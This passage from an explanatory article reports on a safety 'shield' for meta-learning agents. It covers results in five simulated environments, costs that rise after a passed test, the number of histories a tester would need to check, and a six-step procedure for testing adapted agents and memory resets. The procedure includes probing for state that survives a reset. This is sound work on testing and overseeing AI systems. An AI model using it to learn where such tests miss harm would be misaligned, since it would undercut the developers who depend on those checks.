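The theorem does not guarantee that the errors are small. In a related check, the critics' predictions were consistent from one step to the next about 90% of the time in three test environments, but only 70% to 72% in the other two. The program also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before calculating the margin, so the deployed margin differs from the one in the theorem. With a factor of 1.25, and leaving aside a change of units, the costly action in the example would have a probability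 of 30% instead of 17%. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the running system.

### What the shield achieved

The researchers compared the shielded agent with SCARED in five simulated environments. In DarkRoom, an agent on a grid sees only its own position and must find a hidden goal while avoiding hidden hazards. Point and Car are similar tasks for simulated robots. In all three, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the tests. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the agent had to run at speeds that were new but within the training range. The results below are averages over a range of budgets. The last column gives the share of chosen actions with a predicted cost above the enlarged budget.

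| Environment | Change in return | Change in cost | Actions above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | +54% | −44% | 1.6% |
| Point | +36% | −2% | 1.3% |
| Car | +10% | −1% | 2.0% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% | 4.5% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% | 25.8% |

The shield clearly improved both return and cost in DarkRoom and Ant. In HalfCheetah, where the learned model had its largest prediction errors, the agent became much more cautious and earned less reward. For about a fifth of its decisions there, none of the candidates fitted the remaining budget, and drawing more candidates hardly helped.

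In Point and Car, the shield reduced costs by 25% and 20% once the agent had a few episodes of experience. Before that, the shielded agent's costs were higher than SCARED's, which is why the reduction over the whole trial is so small. The shield therefore gave no protection in these two environments during the first episodes, when the agent knew least about the task. MESA's critic had an advantage at this stage because it was trained largely on violations and so started out pessimistic.

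The shielded agent stayed within most budgets, but the violations occurred at budgets near zero, which are the acceptable ones for a serious harm such as a kitchen fire. The method also depends on a signal for each cost, so a gas leak will not count against the budget if the robot has no gas sensor.

In DarkRoom, the full system's average cost was 0.92. Removing the check on actions raised it to 2.00, and removing the training that taught the network to predict its environment raised it to 1.75, both higher than SCARED's 1.66. So the check reduced harm only when the network had learned a good enough summary of its history.

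### How costs can rise after a successful test

The Point and Car agents trained with a memory of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. The researchers later ran them for 100 episodes on the same task, keeping the latest 1,500 steps in memory.

| | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point, episode 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Point, episode 100 | 0.34 | 11.5 |
| Car, episode 20 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Car, episode 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
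| Car, episode 100 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

A tester who stopped at episode 20 might have approved both agents. Their weights never changed, and the shield was active throughout. Car's low cost at episode 50 is also misleading, because the agent was earning almost no reward by then. A test for harm also has to measure usefulness, since an agent that does nothing can look safe.

### How many histories a tester would have to check

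Even a short two-lever game has too many histories for a tester to check them all. With four possible results per pull, 20 pulls allow

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 histories per second, checking them all would take 35 years.

If only the final tally of wins and misses on each lever matters, the number of cases falls to

(23 × 22 × 21) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,771

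A tester could check one history for each tally in under two seconds. One tally can stand for many histories, such as the 11.7 billion that contain each of the four results exactly five times.

But a trained network may respond differently to histories with the same tally of wins and misses, so testing one history per tally may not be enough. Suppose an agent pulls one lever 20 times and gets ten wins followed by ten misses. If training draws fixed payout rates evenly between 0 and 1, only about one in 3.9 million such runs will produce this exact sequence, so training hardly affects how the network responds to it. But a real lever that breaks halfway through could easily produce it. Testing the same tally in a mixed order would not reveal how the agent responds to the broken lever.

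A 21st pull would add only 253 tallies but would multiply the number of histories by four. Ortega and colleagues note more generally that when a task has no such symmetries, the number of cases a network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. A robot cook's experience can't be reduced to a simple tally, so whoever tests the robot has to choose which histories to try.

### Testing the agent after it has adapted

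A developer can do this in six steps:

1. **Sample ordinary histories.** Let the agent adapt to many tasks for as long as it will run in deployment. Save its memory state at several points along the way.
2. **Add rare histories.** Include long runs of bad luck, devices that break, and equal tallies in different orders. Feed these histories to the frozen network and save the resulting states too.
3. **Search for adversarial histories.** Start with an ordinary history and change one result at a time. Keep each change that makes a harmful action more likely.
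4. **Probe the adapted agent.** Copy each saved state and put the copies in the same set of situations, such as a nearby hazard, an instruction to stop, and the test that separates the agent's possible goals. Compare the results with those of an agent that has no experience of the task.
5. **Clear the memory and repeat the probes.** The agent should now behave like one without experience. If it doesn't, something has survived the reset, such as a store of past episodes, a written note or a change to the weights.
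6. **Limit how long memory lasts.** Clear it in deployment before the agent's history becomes longer than those in the tests.

The first four steps take computing time but don't make the deployed agent less capable. Clearing its memory does make it less capable, because it loses what it has learned.

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary histories | One full-length run per history | Rare events and tasks outside the simulator |
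| Rare histories | Time to design them, and the risk of rejecting a good agent over events that never happen | Events that nobody thought of |
| Adversarial search | 60 runs to try every single change to a 20-pull history | Harm that appears only after several changes together |
| Probes | 20,000 runs for 1,000 states and 20 situations | Hazards that the probes leave out, or harm that comes later |
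| Reset test | Another full set of probes | Lasting changes that the agent made to its surroundings |
| Memory limit | Repeated exploration and lost knowledge | Harm that occurs before the limit |

If 3,000 randomly sampled histories produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, provided that histories in deployment have the same distribution as those in the test. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost ten failures among 10,000 robots. The rare and adversarial histories do not improve this estimate, since the developer did not draw them at random, but they can reveal failures that random sampling would almost never find.

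### What clearing the memory costs

Resets bring back the first danger, because the agent has to explore again. In Biedenkapp's game with a hidden 0 or 1, the agent loses half a point on average before it learns the number. If the number stays the same for 100 attempts, an agent that keeps its memory averages 99.5 points. Clearing its memory every ten attempts lowers the average to 95. The loss is small because a wrong guess in this game does no damage. In Point, each reset would put the agent back where it was in the early episodes, when the shield gave no protection.

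The timing of memory resets also matters, because a robot that loses its memory while oil is heating may not know that it turned on the hob. The developer should schedule resets for moments when the robot can safely stop, and test what happens if one occurs at the wrong time.

A full reset at a tested length returns the agent to a starting state that the developer has examined, whereas continually dropping the oldest experience does not. The Point and Car agents continually dropped their oldest experience and still got worse, possibly because, after about 20 episodes, their memory no longer included their first attempts at the task.

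Training with a longer memory can make frequent resets less necessary. In DarkRoom, Kwon and colleagues compared agents trained with memories of 300 and 1,500 steps, and tested both with a memory of 1,500:

| Training memory | Return, episode 10 | Cost, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.83 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

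The agent with the shorter training memory was better at first but much worse later. The shorter memory is therefore the better choice for a robot that will be reset after ten episodes, but the longer memory is safer for one that has to work for 50 episodes without a reset.

A developer who can read the agent's memory may be able to keep a few checked facts after a reset, such as "the left hob is faulty", so that the robot doesn't have to discover the fault again. That note becomes part of the robot's starting memory, so the developer has to repeat the probes with the note in place.
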